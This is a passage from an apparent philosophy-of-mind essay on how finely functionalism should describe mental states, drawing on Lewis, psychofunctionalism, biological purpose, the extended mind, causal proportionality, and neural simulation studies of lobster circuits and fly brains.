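Both seem to be partly right. Noise would make even two exact copies of your brain drift apart, so accumulating differences don't by themselves distinguish a chip from a neuron. It matters whether the chip's errors follow the same pattern as the neuron's, and staying within the band doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the intervals between a neuron's spikes vary randomly by about 1 millisecond, and a chip has the same random variation but runs 0.01 milliseconds late each time. You couldn't detect the delay from a single interval.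 But random errors partly cancel, so after *n* spikes they add up to about √*n* milliseconds, while the delay adds up to 0.01*n*. The delay overtakes the random errors after 10,000 spikes, or about 33 minutes at five spikes a second. If something in the brain keeps correcting the timing, as the majority vote corrects a jolted switch, the delay may never build up.

Aides raises a similar difficulty about switching between a neural circuit and its silicon backup. If both are noisy, they will soon be in slightly different states. Each would behave normally, but switching rapidly between them might produce a signal that neither would produce alone, and the patient might then notice something. Similarly, alternating frames from two slightly different videos can look wrong even when both videos look fine.

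So Chalmers should ask for a chip with approximately the same probabilities of responding in each way, and claim only that approximate isomorphs have approximately the same experiences. This weaker principle holds only if a slight functional difference never makes a large difference to experience, but it is enough for the fading argument. If Joe's responses differ from yours by a few milliseconds, and he complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge, he is still badly wrong about his experience. Godfrey-Smith allows that a physically different system might reproduce everything that matters much.

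The noise reply also suggests a less arbitrary grain for behaviour, one that ignores any difference smaller than the brain's own variability. But how much of that variability counts as noise depends partly on the grain of the description. The random opening and closing of ion channels is noise in a description of neurons, but a description of every molecule might explain it as the result of particular collisions. Only variation from quantum chance would be noise at every grain, and nobody knows how much of the brain's variability comes from that.

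## Stopping where common sense, psychology or biological purpose draws the line

Under the behaviour rule, the functionalist still had to decide how finely to describe behaviour. She could avoid that decision by basing her description of the mind on another source, such as common knowledge about mental states, psychologists' discoveries about them, or the functions for which parts of the brain evolved. That source would need to determine which details to include. It should also provide a reason, beyond our wanting those answers, to count Martians as having minds and Bolivia's economy as having none.

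### What everyone knows

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares mental terms to the names in a detective's story. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X met Z in the billiard room. His listeners have never heard these names before, but the story gives them a meaning, because each name stands for whoever played that part. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

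In Lewis's theory, common-sense psychology takes the place of the story. It consists of platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another. Lewis includes only platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, because he thinks the platitudes give mental words their meanings, and the meanings of words are common knowledge. So the definition of pain can include the fact that pain makes people want it to stop, but not the fact that C-fibers carry it.

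The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a short theory of this kind. Injury tends to cause pain, which tends to cause wincing or moaning, anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire to be out of that state. The corresponding definition is:

A creature is in pain if and only if there are states *p*, *a*, *b* and *d* such that injury tends to cause *p*, *p* tends to cause *a*, *b* and *d* as well as wincing or moaning, and the creature is in *p*.

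The letters *a*, *b* and *d* are meant to stand for the anxiety, the belief and the desire, but the definition doesn't distinguish them, because it describes each only as something that *p* tends to cause. If three states fit, they still fit after we swap their letters. Lewis holds that the terms of a theory name nothing if two different sets of states satisfy it equally well. A usable theory therefore needs more platitudes, for example that anxiety keeps people awake. His method thus requires at least enough detail to tell the states apart.

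Some platitudes may be false, so Lewis requires only that most of them hold. Common sense doesn't determine how many count as "most", and the choice matters a good deal. With five platitudes, a creature can satisfy at least four in 6 ways and at least three in 16 ways.

This tolerance also creates an exception to the second premise of the collapse argument, that adding detail can exclude systems but never admit new ones. A creature that satisfies one of three platitudes doesn't satisfy most of them. If we add two more and it satisfies both, it qualifies with three of five. A functionalist who defines pain by most of its platitudes can therefore sometimes correct chauvinism by adding platitudes. The exception disappears if she requires every detail to match, as the collapse argument does at the finest grain.

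Common-sense functionalism allows Martians to have mental states, because the platitudes that define those states don't mention what anyone is made of. It probably also allows the population of China to have them, since the artificial body they control would wince and moan in the right circumstances. Defenders of the approach reply that people know more about minds than they can state at once, and that patient questioning would draw out the rest. They add that common sense changes as people learn some science, as it did when Freud's ideas became familiar.

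The last point makes this choice of where to stop look less principled. If everyone learned neuroscience, the platitudes would become more detailed, and some animals that met the old definition of pain might not meet the new one. Lewis could answer that the word "pain" would have changed its meaning while the animals stayed the same. That seems correct, but it means that common knowledge determines only how finely the word is defined. Someone who wants to know which creatures suffer might reasonably ask why the answer should depend on how much most people know.

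### The madman and the Martian

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis described two creatures that he thought could be in pain. The madman is a human whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to be rid of it. The Martian reacts to injury as we do, but he has a hydraulic mind. When you pinch his skin, many small cavities in his feet inflate, which has the usual effects of pain. Simple functionalism implies that the madman is not in pain, and simple identity theory implies that the Martian is not.

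Lewis proposed that someone is in pain if he is in the state that occupies the pain role in the appropriate population. Preferably, that population should include us, since "pain" is our word, and include the creature in question. The creature should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. For the Martian, the population of Martians meets all of these criteria except including us. For the madman, the human species meets all of them except that he is exceptional in it. He is in pain because his C-fibers are firing, and C-fiber firing plays the pain role in most people. In *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, Block describes this theory as a mixture of functionalism and physicalism.

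Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, similarly corrects his earlier account of how the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what Karl believes and wants. If Karl is human, it is a mistake to consider him alone. A creature that was mad, alien and the only one of its kind would have no suitable population, and Lewis denied that it could be in pain.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, also denied that his theory leaves out how pain feels. He included in pain's causal role its tendency to make people judge that they are in pain and to let them recognize it when it returns, and he saw no further question about how the state feels. But then how the madman feels depends partly on other people. If nearly everyone came to be wired as he is, his state might no longer be pain, though nothing in him had changed.

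The theory also has to specify how finely to describe the physical state. If we describe the madman's C-fibers in enough detail, nobody else is in his state, so the theory implies that he isn't in pain. The platitudes don't help to choose this grain, because they don't mention C-fibers.

*Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper about Lewis's functionalism, argues that the reliance on populations leads to indeterminacy on a much larger scale. Because one person barely affects the statistics of a large population, almost any coherent set of mental states would fit a given individual equally well. For example, let *K* be C-fiber firing in everyone except you, and some unrelated brain event in you. Among eight billion people, *K* plays the pain role almost exactly as often as C-fiber firing does. Lewis could sensibly reply that *K* is too artificial to count as a state, but this relies on a view about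 which physical kinds are genuine, and the platitudes don't provide one.

### What psychologists discover

Psychofunctionalists define mental states by their roles in scientific psychology, so their definitions can include causes and effects that ordinary people don't know about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory might distinguish depression from sadness or listlessness where intuition can't. It would leave out states for which scientists found no evidence, perhaps including buyer's regret, even if everyone believed in them. Because it requires more of a system than common-sense platitudes do, it is more likely to exclude the population of China from having mental states.

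Block objected that this makes psychofunctionalism chauvinist. Suppose we meet Martians who satisfy our platitudes about the mind roughly as well as we do. We trade with them, read their novels and watch their films. Then psychologists from the two planets discover that very different processes underlie their behavior and ours. Psychofunctionalism implies that the Martians have none of our mental states, and Block thought it absurd to conclude this from a difference in psychology.

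People who hear a list of words tend to remember the last few best, which psychologists call the recency effect. *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, by Wadham, discusses the philosopher Andy Clark's example of a Martian that is just like us except that its memory lacks effects of this kind. It would be odd to say that this Martian can't remember anything.

Many psychofunctionalists accept that only creatures with a psychology like ours share our mental states. This is harder to accept for pain than for states that only psychologists talk about, since it would mean that an injured Martian isn't in pain if its memory for lists works differently from ours. A psychofunctionalist could say that only the parts of psychology that concern pain matter. But pain affects attention, mood and memory, and each of these affects other things, so she would have to decide which of these effects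 to include.

Block considered whether a functionalist could instead use a universal psychology, one that applied to every possible creature with a mind. He objected that to know which systems the theory should cover, we would already have to know which systems have minds, and a theory of mind was supposed to tell us which ones do.

Even human psychology doesn't have one definite grain, because psychologists use neuroscience to explain their findings. In 1978 Jon Levine, Newton Gordon and Howard Fields studied people who had just had teeth removed. Some of them felt less pain after a placebo. When the researchers gave these patients naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, their pain increased. This suggests the placebo worked by releasing the body's own opioids.

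A psychologist could record the result as "expecting relief reduces pain", which might also be true of a hydraulic Martian. She could say instead that the expectation releases a pain-reducing substance, which another substance can block. Or she could name the opioids and their receptors, which would exclude the Martian. All three descriptions are true, and psychology journals would publish any of them.

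Requiring that the definition contain no neural vocabulary doesn't help, because the Ramsey method works as well on "opioid receptor" as on "pain". The same method could turn a complete theory of the brain's chemistry into a very long functional definition.

Psychologists do have a reason to avoid very coarse categories. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (Wheeler 2015) examines Rupert's dilemma about whether someone's notebook could be part of his memory. If psychologists define memory finely enough to include effects like recency, the notebook doesn't qualify. If they define it coarsely enough to include the notebook, the category explains very little. This is a good argument for including *some* of the detail that psychologists discover. But a category that explains human memory well may still be the wrong one for deciding whether a Martian has memory.

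### What the parts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but it is only *for* pumping. Lycan and the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober thought functionalists should use "function" in this sense. On the most common account, a part is for whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to preserve them. A functional description would then include what the brain's parts are for and leave out everything else they do.

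Requiring a purpose excludes systems that have the right organization by accident. Lycan discusses a pail of water standing in the sun, an example he credits to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss. There is so much activity among the currents and bacteria in the pail that its parts might, for a moment, happen to be related as a human being's are. But nothing in the pail has the purpose of producing that pattern, so on Lycan's view the pail has no mind.

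The restriction also excludes a lot of chemistry. The color of brain tissue has causes and effects, but presumably selection didn't favor brains for being pinkish gray. The restriction can also explain the madman without making his feelings depend on what his neighbors are like now. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping even if it can't pump. Likewise, the madman's C-fibers still have the function of protecting him from injury, even though they actually make him snap his fingers.

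The appeal to purpose is less useful for excluding Bolivia's economy and the population of China, because people organize both deliberately. If designers' purposes count, both systems still qualify. If only purposes that come from natural selection count, both are excluded, but so is every artificial device, including a chip that replaces a damaged neuron.

Appealing to biological purpose also leaves open which level of description to use. The philosopher of biology Karen Neander gave the example of a trait that changed the structure of an antelope's hemoglobin. The change helped the animal take up more oxygen, which let it live at a higher altitude and so helped it survive. Selection favored the trait for all of these effects, since each helped bring about the next. Similarly, a pain-sensing nerve cell lets ions through its membrane, which makes it fire, which warns the brain of an injury,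 which protects the body. Defining pain by the movement of ions excludes the Martian, while defining it by the warning includes him but might also include a very simple alarm system.

Natural selection can also act on fine chemical details. For example, it may have preserved ATP as both a signal and a fuel. A functionalist who counts every purpose of every molecule will exclude some chemical differences but keep many others.

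Purpose-based functionalism is unusual in resisting collapse even at the finest grain. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to recognize them. Davidson argued that Swampman's words would have no meaning because he had never learned them. The case creates a similar difficulty for Lycan's view of pain. Swampman's nerve cells have no ancestors, so natural selection has given them no purpose. If pain requires states with a purpose, Swampman can burn his hand and scream without being in pain.

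Swampman has every physical state that Davidson's brain had, including whatever state *B* the identity theorist identifies with pain, but he lacks the purpose-based state *F*. So *F* and *B* are different properties, and adding more detail about the present brain cannot make them the same.

The drawback is that whether Swampman suffers depends on events before he existed. If he had descendants, natural selection could eventually give their nerve cells purposes. Pain would then first appear in some later generation, even though what happened inside them when they burned their hands might be the same as what had happened inside him. Neander and some other defenders of evolutionary purposes accept that Swampman's organs have no functions, and point out that such coincidences never occur. This reply is reasonable for biological classification, since biologists can ignore Swampman. It is less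 satisfactory for pain, because someone who watched him burn his hand would have good reason to help him, whatever his ancestry.

Another option is to define a part's purpose as whatever it does *now* that tends to keep the organism alive. Swampman's nerve cells would then have the same purposes as Davidson's, and the pail would still have no mind. But this removes the protection against collapse, because an exact physical copy in the same surroundings would always have the same purposes.

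### Notebooks and unused programs

Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that some of a person's beliefs can be outside their head. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything down in a notebook. He wants to visit the same museum, looks up the address and sets off too. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role in guiding action, and the notebook plays that role for Otto, then he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

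Clark accepts this conclusion but doesn't want every book to count. According to Wadham, he requires that the record be reliably available, typically used, more or less automatically trusted, and easy to consult.

In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak turned this argument against functionalism. He started from the intuition that a Martian could have mental states like ours despite a very different physical makeup. A functionalist has to set her grain coarse enough to allow this. *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013) describes one possible Martian that stores its memories as ink marks inside its body. If those marks can be beliefs, it is hard to see why Otto's can't be, since the main difference is that his are outside his skin, and location alone isn't a difference in function.

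Sprevak then used imaginary Martians to argue against each of Clark's conditions. One Martian's memories are only sometimes available, but they are still memories. Another runs a quick plausibility check on everything it recalls, and a third finds recalling things difficult, but both still have beliefs. Without these conditions, a book that you own and have never opened could contain your beliefs. The same reasoning applies to mental processes. A Martian might be born with an ability to calculate dates in the Mayan calendar and never use it. If that ability is part of the Martian's mind, then an unused program on your computer that calculates such dates is part of your mind.

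If functionalists set the grain coarse enough to include the Martians, they also make notebooks and unused programs part of people's minds. A grain fine enough to exclude the notebooks excludes the Martians too. Sprevak thought the first result absurd and the second contrary to functionalism's main motivation, and he suggested that functionalism is false.

A psychofunctionalist can choose the finer grain and give up the claim that Martians could share our mental states. *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* makes this easier to accept by suggesting that creatures storing memories in ink would be unlikely to evolve. That is probably right, but an engineer could build one, and functionalists have usually wanted their theory to cover possible minds as well as likely ones.

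Biological purpose gives a better reason for treating the Martian and Otto differently. If the Martian's ink marks are part of a memory system that evolved to guide its behavior, they have a purpose that no ordinary notebook has. And if none of its ancestors used the ability to calculate Mayan calendar dates, selection can't have favored the ability for that use. But a functionalist who gives this answer must deny that an artificial memory implant could hold someone's beliefs, unless she also counts purposes that come from designers and users. If she does, Otto's notebook has a purpose too.

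The philosopher Milojević denies that the known versions of functionalism imply that minds extend into the world. One way to defend this is to use one standard for what makes a state psychological at all and another for what makes it a *belief*, as *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* does. Human beliefs have particular connections with consciousness and deliberate judgment, and a functionalist can include these in her definition of human belief. Martians have their own interrelated states, which can be psychological without being the same as ours. Otto's notebook may lack the right connections to the rest of his mind, and it has none to a Martian's mind.

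This is a good reply to the notebook problem, because it lets the functionalist describe belief in fine detail without denying that Martians have minds. But it saves less of the original intuition than it seems to, since most people who share that intuition think a Martian could feel *pain*, not just have some psychological state or other. To allow for Martian pain, the functionalist has to say which of pain's connections a Martian must share with us, which means again choosing how finely to describe pain.

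Wadham instead finds a gap in the reasoning that Clark and Sprevak share. They take each difference between a doubtful case and an ordinary one, and describe a Martian that differs from us only in that respect. If the Martian still has beliefs, they conclude that the difference doesn't matter. But several differences can matter together even when none of them matters alone. Wadham compares this reasoning to that of someone who insists that a drumstick is a pen. If you object that it can't write, this person replies that a pen that has run out of ink can't write either. The drumstick still isn't a pen, even though this person can answer every other objection in a similar way.

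Suppose that ordinary beliefs have ten typical features and that a state needs at least six of them to be a belief. The states of Clark's and Sprevak's Martians each lack only one feature, so they all count as beliefs. If Otto's notebook entries have only four of the features, they aren't beliefs. Wadham mentions some ways in which the entries might be untypical. Beliefs usually respond to evidence and usually aren't voluntary, and blinding someone doesn't usually stop him from using them.

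The reply fits well with Lewis's requirement that *most* of the platitudes hold, and it shows that Sprevak's argument is incomplete. But it doesn't specify how many platitudes must hold. Wadham accepts that there may be no definite answer about cases in the middle, and this is tolerable for notebooks. Sprevak could also describe a single Martian that lacks everything Otto's notebook lacks and has to use an internal eye to read a book of ink marks in its chest. A functionalist who thinks this Martian has beliefs has no functional reason to deny them to Otto. But it is much less obvious that this Martian's ink marks are beliefs than that a Martian with an unreliable memory has beliefs.

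## Stopping where further detail makes no causal difference

A functionalist who appeals to common sense, psychology or biological purpose still has to decide how much detail to include, and she could try to do so by looking at causes and effects. According to the collapse argument, every physical difference in the brain counts because it has some effect, but most of those effects have nothing to do with pain. If a detail makes no difference to what pain causes, she has a reason to leave it out, and she can stop refining her description once only such details are left to add.

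### Causes that fit their effects

Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson card, so it seems better to say that it pecked because the card was red. The philosopher Stephen Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when it is enough for the effect and includes nothing the effect didn't need.

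Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise. He treats a less specific state as part of a more specific one, as driving home is part of speeding home. He also says that *x* screens off *y* from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. A cause then has to meet two conditions:

- none of its parts screens it off from the effect
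- it screens off anything that it is part of

Being scarlet fails the first condition because it includes being red, and the pigeon would also have pecked at a red card that wasn't scarlet. Being colored fails the second because the pigeon would not have pecked at a card that was colored but not red.

Yablo applies the principle to a pain and the brain state underlying it. If you would still have winced when other neural activity realized your pain, then the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause of your wincing. This supports keeping pain distinct from the full physical state only if your pain could have had a different neural realizer, which a functionalist who put every physical detail into pain's functional role would deny.

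She could instead list all the types, broad and narrow, that your brain state belongs to, and pick the one proportional to wincing. That type wouldn't be pain either, because people also wince at bad singing. To pick out pain, she would have to specify a whole set of effects.

James Woodward starts from variables instead of single events. In Woodward (2018), *Explanatory Autonomy*, a finer variable is *conditionally irrelevant* to an effect if, with the value of a coarser variable fixed, further changes in the finer one make no difference to the effect. The motions of the molecules in a gas affect whether its container bursts, because they determine the pressure. But given the pressure, it doesn't matter which molecule is where. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, adds that this independence can be partial, so that some lower-level details still matter and others don't.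 For instance, whether the gas is corroding the container can matter even when the pressure is fixed.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach recommends explanations that are either too specific or so general that they are almost empty. For example, a variable might have only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not at the other, so every change in the variable goes with a change in the pecking, but the variable leaves out what the pigeon does with crimson or green cards. A variable with the values "in a situation that makes it peck" and "not in such a situation" fits the pecking perfectly, but it is so general that it explains almost nothing.

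Woodward accepts the scarlet and cyan example and replies that an explanation is better the more it reveals about how the effect depends on its causes. He also applies his criteria only to explanations that someone can actually write down, which excludes a derivation of stock prices from particle physics. This is sensible advice for scientists but less helpful for deciding what pain is, since whether a Martian is in pain presumably doesn't depend on which explanations we can write down.

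### A grain with dynamics of its own

Conditional irrelevance has a simple mathematical form when the effect is the system's own next state. Let *F* take each detailed state *s* to its successor *F*(*s*). A coarse-graining *g* has its own dynamics if *g*(*F*(*s*)) depends only on *g*(*s*), so that *g*(*F*(*s*)) = *g*(*F*(*s*′)) whenever *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s*′). A system with inputs has one map *F* for each input, and all of them must meet this condition. In the earlier example of the three-switch parity detector, the majority value meets it but the value of the first switch doesn't, because 100 and 111 agree on the first switch but lead to 000 and 111, respectively, on an input of 0.

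The condition rules out many groupings but leaves far too many. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight states into classes, and 1,102 of them have dynamics of their own. In 225 of these, no class contains both an odd and an even state. The other 877 put 000 and 111 in the same class, which is enough because the detector's next state is always one of those two. The 1,102 include the finest grouping, with each state in its own class, and the coarsest, with all eight states in one class. If we also require the class and the input to determine what the detector reports, only the 225 remain, and the coarsest of them is the odd-or-even grouping. We therefore reach that grouping only after deciding that the detector's report is the effect we care about.

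The result also depends on which states we consider. If nothing disturbs the detector, it is always in 000 or 111, so the first switch always agrees with the majority and its current value perfectly predicts its future values. This is no longer true when a jolt puts the detector into a state like 100. A grain may therefore have its own dynamics in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use a related idea in *Software in the natural world* to ask when a natural system runs something like software. If a program contains the instruction *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on *a* and *b* but not on what the electrons in the transistors are doing. They call a large-scale level *causally closed* when intervening on its variables is enough to guarantee particular outcomes at the same level. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025)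 defines closure for noisy systems in terms of prediction. A large-scale level is closed if someone who knows its past could not predict its future any better by also knowing the detailed past.

Rosas and colleagues also report a reason to expect closed levels in living things. An organism has to control itself and its surroundings to survive, and some interventions are much easier than others. It is easy to warm a glass of water and almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in it. An organism can control itself through easy, coarse interventions only if they have reliable coarse results. This makes closed levels in the brain plausible, but it doesn't establish how coarse they are, and Rosas and colleagues find that one system can have a hierarchy of closed levels.

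### The rhythm of a lobster's stomach

The clearest evidence that neural details can vary without changing an effect comes from a small circuit in crustaceans. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order. This pattern, called the pyloric rhythm, drives muscles that filter food in the stomach.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), using one model cell for each kind of neuron. They took five versions of the first cell, five of the second and six of the third, each with a different mix of ion channels. They allowed five strengths for four of the seven synapses between the cells, and six for the other three. The 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths gave 20.25 million circuits.

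About 20 percent of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder then compared these circuits with recordings from real lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the delays between bursts. About 450,000 circuits, or 2 percent of the total, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. Some of these had nearly identical rhythms despite very different synapses and ion channels.

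The simulation left out the branching shapes of the neurons, most of the other cells in the circuit, and the chemicals that adjust the rhythm in a living animal, but it preserved the timing of the bursts. If that timing is the effect we care about, much of the variation in channels and synapses is irrelevant among the combinations that work. However, 98 percent of the combinations failed, so these details do matter when we vary one and hold the others fixed.

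Matching in normal conditions also doesn't guarantee matching in others. In 2012 Lamont Tang and colleagues warmed the same circuit taken from crabs. Within the crabs' usual temperature range, the rhythm sped up but kept its order. Above about 23 °C it broke down, in different ways in different animals. Circuits that match at the grain of the rhythm can therefore have different futures at that same grain, just as 100 and 111 do when we look only at the first switch. This matters for a mind only if its functional organization has to include what would happen in a fever.

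### One neuron and a whole fly

A functionalist who stops at the level of neurons needs to know how much of what happens inside a neuron affects other neurons. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London addressed a version of this question in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random input to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, with more than a thousand synapses spread over its branches. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would fire.

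The networks needed between five and eight layers to do this well. The best had about a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen one without. When Beniaguev, Segev and London removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The effect of these receptors depends on the voltage nearby, so they let synapses on the same branch strengthen one another's effects. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later designed a model with slowly fading internal memories that matched the same neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the earlier networks had needed millions.

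A score of 0.99 is less exact than it sounds. If a neuron fires once a second, there are 999 silent milliseconds for each spike. On average, about ten of them will get a higher rating than the spike, though many of those are probably right next to it.

This work preserved one effect, the spikes that leave the cell body. The "neuron" was a simulation whose synapses never changed in strength. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* points out that a single branch of a neuron can produce local spikes and release transmitter with little or no effect on the cell body. If so, some of what a neuron does to its neighbors doesn't show up in the spikes that the networks learned to predict. Cao also allows that we might ignore changes in synaptic strength if we want to match a brain for only a few hundred milliseconds, although even then some adaptation may matter. So how much of the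 neuron's interior matters depends on which outputs we count and how far ahead we look.

Simulations of the fruit fly's brain leave out much more. They rely on a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons that researchers traced in electron-microscope images of one fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 125,000 neurons from this map in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). Every model neuron follows the same rule. Excitatory signals raise its voltage, inhibitory signals lower it, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The model includes almost nothing specific to a given cell except its connections and a prediction of whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

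When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-tasting neurons in their model, the activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds with. The model also predicted which neurons in between were involved, and about nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments on real flies, even though the model left out the shapes of the cells, direct electrical connections between them, spontaneous activity, learning, and the slower chemical signals that accompany hunger. It preserved which neurons respond to a taste and whether the fly starts to feed, but it could not show how a hungry fly differs from a full one because nothing in it corresponds to hunger.

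In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from the map but had to find the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the connections by training the model to track movement in videos. The trained model's activity agreed with recordings from many earlier experiments. In 2026, the company Eon Systems linked a version of Shiu's model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed. A few of the model's neurons selected the movements, while separate software coordinated the legs, so the body's behavior is weaker evidence about the brain model than it might appear.

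These studies show that a simplified model can predict a chosen output reasonably well from a chosen input. That is encouraging for a functionalist who hopes to stop at neurons and their connections. But none of the studies tested whether the coarse description has dynamics of its own in the strict sense, and a small error in each prediction could still grow over hours of continuous activity.

### Whether the brain's levels separate

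Physicists can often ignore fine detail because it changes much faster than the quantities they care about. A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, while the temperature of a room takes minutes to change. Over those minutes the molecular motions average out, and only their average affects the temperature. This *separation of scales* often explains why a coarse variable has dynamics of its own, at least approximately.

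The brain has no comparable gap. An ion channel may stay open for about a millisecond, roughly as long as a spike lasts. A neuron adds up its inputs over tens of milliseconds, about the length of one cycle of a fast brain rhythm. Synapses change over periods from a fraction of a second to years. Drawing on this kind of fact, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025) that a computer's program can be separated from its hardware, but a brain's algorithm can't be cleanly separated from the material that carries it out. Ion channels, branches of neurons, circuits and whole-brain patterns continually affect one another, discrete spikes occur within continuous electrical and chemical changes, and the need to save energy shapes activity at every level.

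Cao suggests something similar with Wimsatt's term "causal thicket". In a thicket, distinct levels break down and no single scale is the obvious one to describe. Wimsatt thought that neurophysiology and psychology were mostly thickets.

A coarse grain can have its own dynamics even if it and finer levels influence each other. A whole-brain rhythm could affect ion channels, and the channels could affect the rhythm, without the rhythm's future depending on *which* channels were open. To show that no coarse grain has its own dynamics, Milinkovic and Aru need cases where two brains in the same coarse state later enter different coarse states because of a difference below that grain.

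Some grains of description leave out detail that affects behavior. In 2008 Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to lick when they felt electrical stimulation of the part of the cortex that receives whisker signals. They then stimulated one neuron at a time, and the rats licked slightly more often than without stimulation. A description that gives only the average activity of thousands of neurons would hardly change with one extra burst from a single cell, yet the burst sometimes changed what the rat did. This counts only against stopping at averages, not against stopping at individual neurons. To rule out the grain of individual neurons as well, one would have to find differences inside neurons that change later behavior without first changing when some neuron fires. Chemical signals that spread between cells are the most likely place to look, though most of them have their known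 effects on behavior by changing how neurons fire.

The evidence makes it unlikely that brains have a perfectly closed grain above the molecules, but doesn't rule one out. The functionalist will probably have to accept a grain that omits a few details that occasionally matter.

### Reading the grain off the system

Two papers from 2026 propose that the organization relevant to consciousness should come from a system's own dynamics, not from anyone's description of it. Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai (2026) call this view *intrinsic computational functionalism* in their paper of the same name. They respond to the objection that computation exists only relative to an observer, since the same series of voltages could stand for a Beethoven symphony, the symphony backward or a list of share prices. They agree that such labels are arbitrary, but point out that whether a voltage opens a gate in a circuit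 doesn't depend on what anybody calls it. They require that a property relevant to consciousness stay the same when we rename the system's variables and show up in how the system would respond to interventions.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, turn this into conditions on how to sort a system's physical states into classes. One condition is that *g* has its own dynamics. Another is that interventions produce regular changes in which class the system is in.

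Kanai and Ma illustrate the approach with a device that has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the old value of *x*, reversed if the input is 1. The device outputs *x*. A table listing the right output for every series of inputs would behave in the same way. Kanai and Ma exclude the table by examining its components, which is also how one has to exclude Blockhead. An experimenter can hold *y* at 1 in the device and see what follows, but can't do the same with the table unless one of its components plays the role of *y*. The same test excludes a circuit that uses a new pair of components for each step, since no single component plays the role of *y* throughout.

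This gives the functionalist a reason to look inside the system, which the behaviour rule lacked, and it doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation. But it doesn't settle how much detail she should include. At the finest level they consider, Kanai and Ma put two states in the same class only if no admissible intervention and measurement could reveal a difference between them. If we may measure the position of every molecule, each class shrinks to a single physical state, which is the finest grain possible. If we may measure only the system's output, the classes depend only on behaviour, which Blockhead can match. Kanai and Ma require the admissible interventions and measurements to belong to the system's own organization, but a brain's molecules belong to its organization as much as its neurons do.

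They acknowledge that a system can meet all their conditions at several grains, and they leave open how to choose among those grains. Their main conclusion is that if consciousness depends on organization at the relevant grain at all, two systems with the same organization at that grain have the same conscious properties.

Ma and Kanai mention some measures that might be used to choose a grain. One is *effective information*, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed. To calculate it, one puts the system into a randomly chosen state and measures how much information its next state gives about that state. For the parity detector, the fine and coarse grains tie at one bit. If we choose at random among the eight switch positions, the next state shows only whether the chosen position was odd or even. If we choose at random between "odd" and "even" directly, the next state shows the same thing.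 Some systems don't produce ties, but Ma and Kanai concede that different measures can lead to different grains for the same system. They say the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be, and they hope that experiments on rival theories will settle it.

Bishop and Nasuto reject the proposal for another reason. They agree that a system's causal organization doesn't depend on an observer, but they think two systems could share it and still differ in what they physically are. On their view, a system is conscious only if it *is* the right metabolic process, whatever its causal organization. They reject functionalism at every grain, so their view doesn't help a functionalist decide where to stop adding detail. It also leaves unclear what a metabolic process is apart from what its parts do to one another.

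### Which effects count

The proposals in this section all need someone to choose an effect, and different effects can require different grains. If you prick the sole of the foot of someone with a complete spinal cord injury, the leg may pull away although the person feels nothing. Someone given a muscle-paralyzing drug but no anesthetic can feel the same prick and be unable to move. If we sort people's states by whether the leg withdraws, we group the first person with ordinary people in pain and leave out the second. If we sort them by what people later say they felt, we include the second and leave out the first. Neither grouping is a finer version of the other, so adding detail to one will not turn it into the other.

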